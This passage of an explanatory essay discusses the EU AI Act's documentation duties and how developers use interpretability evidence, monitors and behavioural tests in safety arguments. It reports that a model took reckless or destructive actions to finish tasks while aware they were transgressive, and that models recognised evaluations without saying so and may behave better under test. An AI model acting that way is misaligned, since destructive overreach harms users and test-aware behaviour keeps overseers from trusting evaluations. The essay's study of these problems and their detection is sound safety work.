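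The Act also makes it less likely that anyone will act as Mahale's second analyst. Under one of its procedures, providers assess their own systems. Under another, an outside body examines the documentation but can get access to the trained model only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, so it would rarely be able to repeat a circuit analysis.

According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the amendments delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Future standards could still require evidence from inside the model. The amendments also simplify the documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

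A provider may still include a circuit, but this carries some legal risk. The Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. For smaller companies, the lower figure applies. Whether an unstable circuit would count as misleading is untested, but the provider would reduce the risk by stating which settings and prompts the circuit depends on.

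### How do developers use evidence from inside their models?

AI developers' recent safety documents use interpretability, but mostly not circuits. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This claim is about what the model represents while it acts, so it does not require a list of the components that produced the action.

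Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a different method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activation. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompts.

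A similar tool that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview could invent content. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, notes on that model's system card, analysts treated a concept as solid evidence if it appeared consistently in the tool's output at many positions in the text. This criterion resembles an inclusion frequency and has the same weakness, because a tool with a constant bias would also produce the same concept repeatedly. Checking with an independent method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, protects better against such a bias.

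Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses its uncertainty in words. It argues from eight main claims, including that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that Anthropic's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. None of the eight claims mentions a circuit or a component. The limitations listed in the report include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

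The outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had reservations about this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that AI companies do not state their safety claims in a standard form that others could verify or refute. Others could at least check a table of inclusion frequencies, but it would answer only a small part of the question.

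Research priorities have also moved away from circuits. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on breaking networks into components and explaining how these interact. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of incidents. Anthropic already runs monitors that read the model's activations, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

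*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers often assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but have largely not tested this. It recommends treating interpretability as one safeguard among several rather than a guarantee.

### Testing the intervention instead

For many safety arguments, a developer could test an intervention directly without claiming to have found the right components. Suppose the developer ablates 40 heads to stop a model from writing malicious code. The developer then needs evidence that the modified model no longer writes such code and still does its ordinary work. Both are behaviours that the developer can test with fresh prompts. If another analyst ablated 40 different heads and both modified models passed the same tests, the difference between the lists would hardly matter.

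The tests also put an upper bound on the failure rate, which inclusion frequencies cannot do. If the modified model produces no malicious code on 3,000 independent prompts, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.1% would still allow 1,000 failures in a million such requests.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gives another reason to prefer such tests. Researchers can easily fool themselves about what they have found inside a model, and an objective task lets them notice. For example, a developer could ablate 40 random heads as a comparison. If ablating the random heads reduced malicious code just as much, the explanation based on the chosen heads would be in doubt, even if every rerun had selected them.

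Behavioural tests have a serious weakness, however, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Cotra adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Interventions inside the model can help. Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* how Anthropic looked in the model's activations for unspoken signs that it recognised a test, suppressed them, and measured whether the model's behaviour changed. This method requires finding the right signal, but not a complete or unique list of components.

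The unlearning results suggest that a model may pass every test and still contain the knowledge it needs for the behaviour, so the developer should also try to bring the behaviour back, for example with a small amount of retraining or with prompts from people hired to break the safeguard. If these attempts fail, that is some evidence that the model has no other route to the behaviour, though it covers only the methods tried.

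A stable component list is still useful when a safeguard depends on particular components. A monitor that reads three attention heads will miss the behaviour when the model produces it through a fourth. Reruns with different search orders may reveal such a substitute before the monitor is deployed, and selection frequencies for each prompt template may indicate which kinds of prompt to test most thoroughly.
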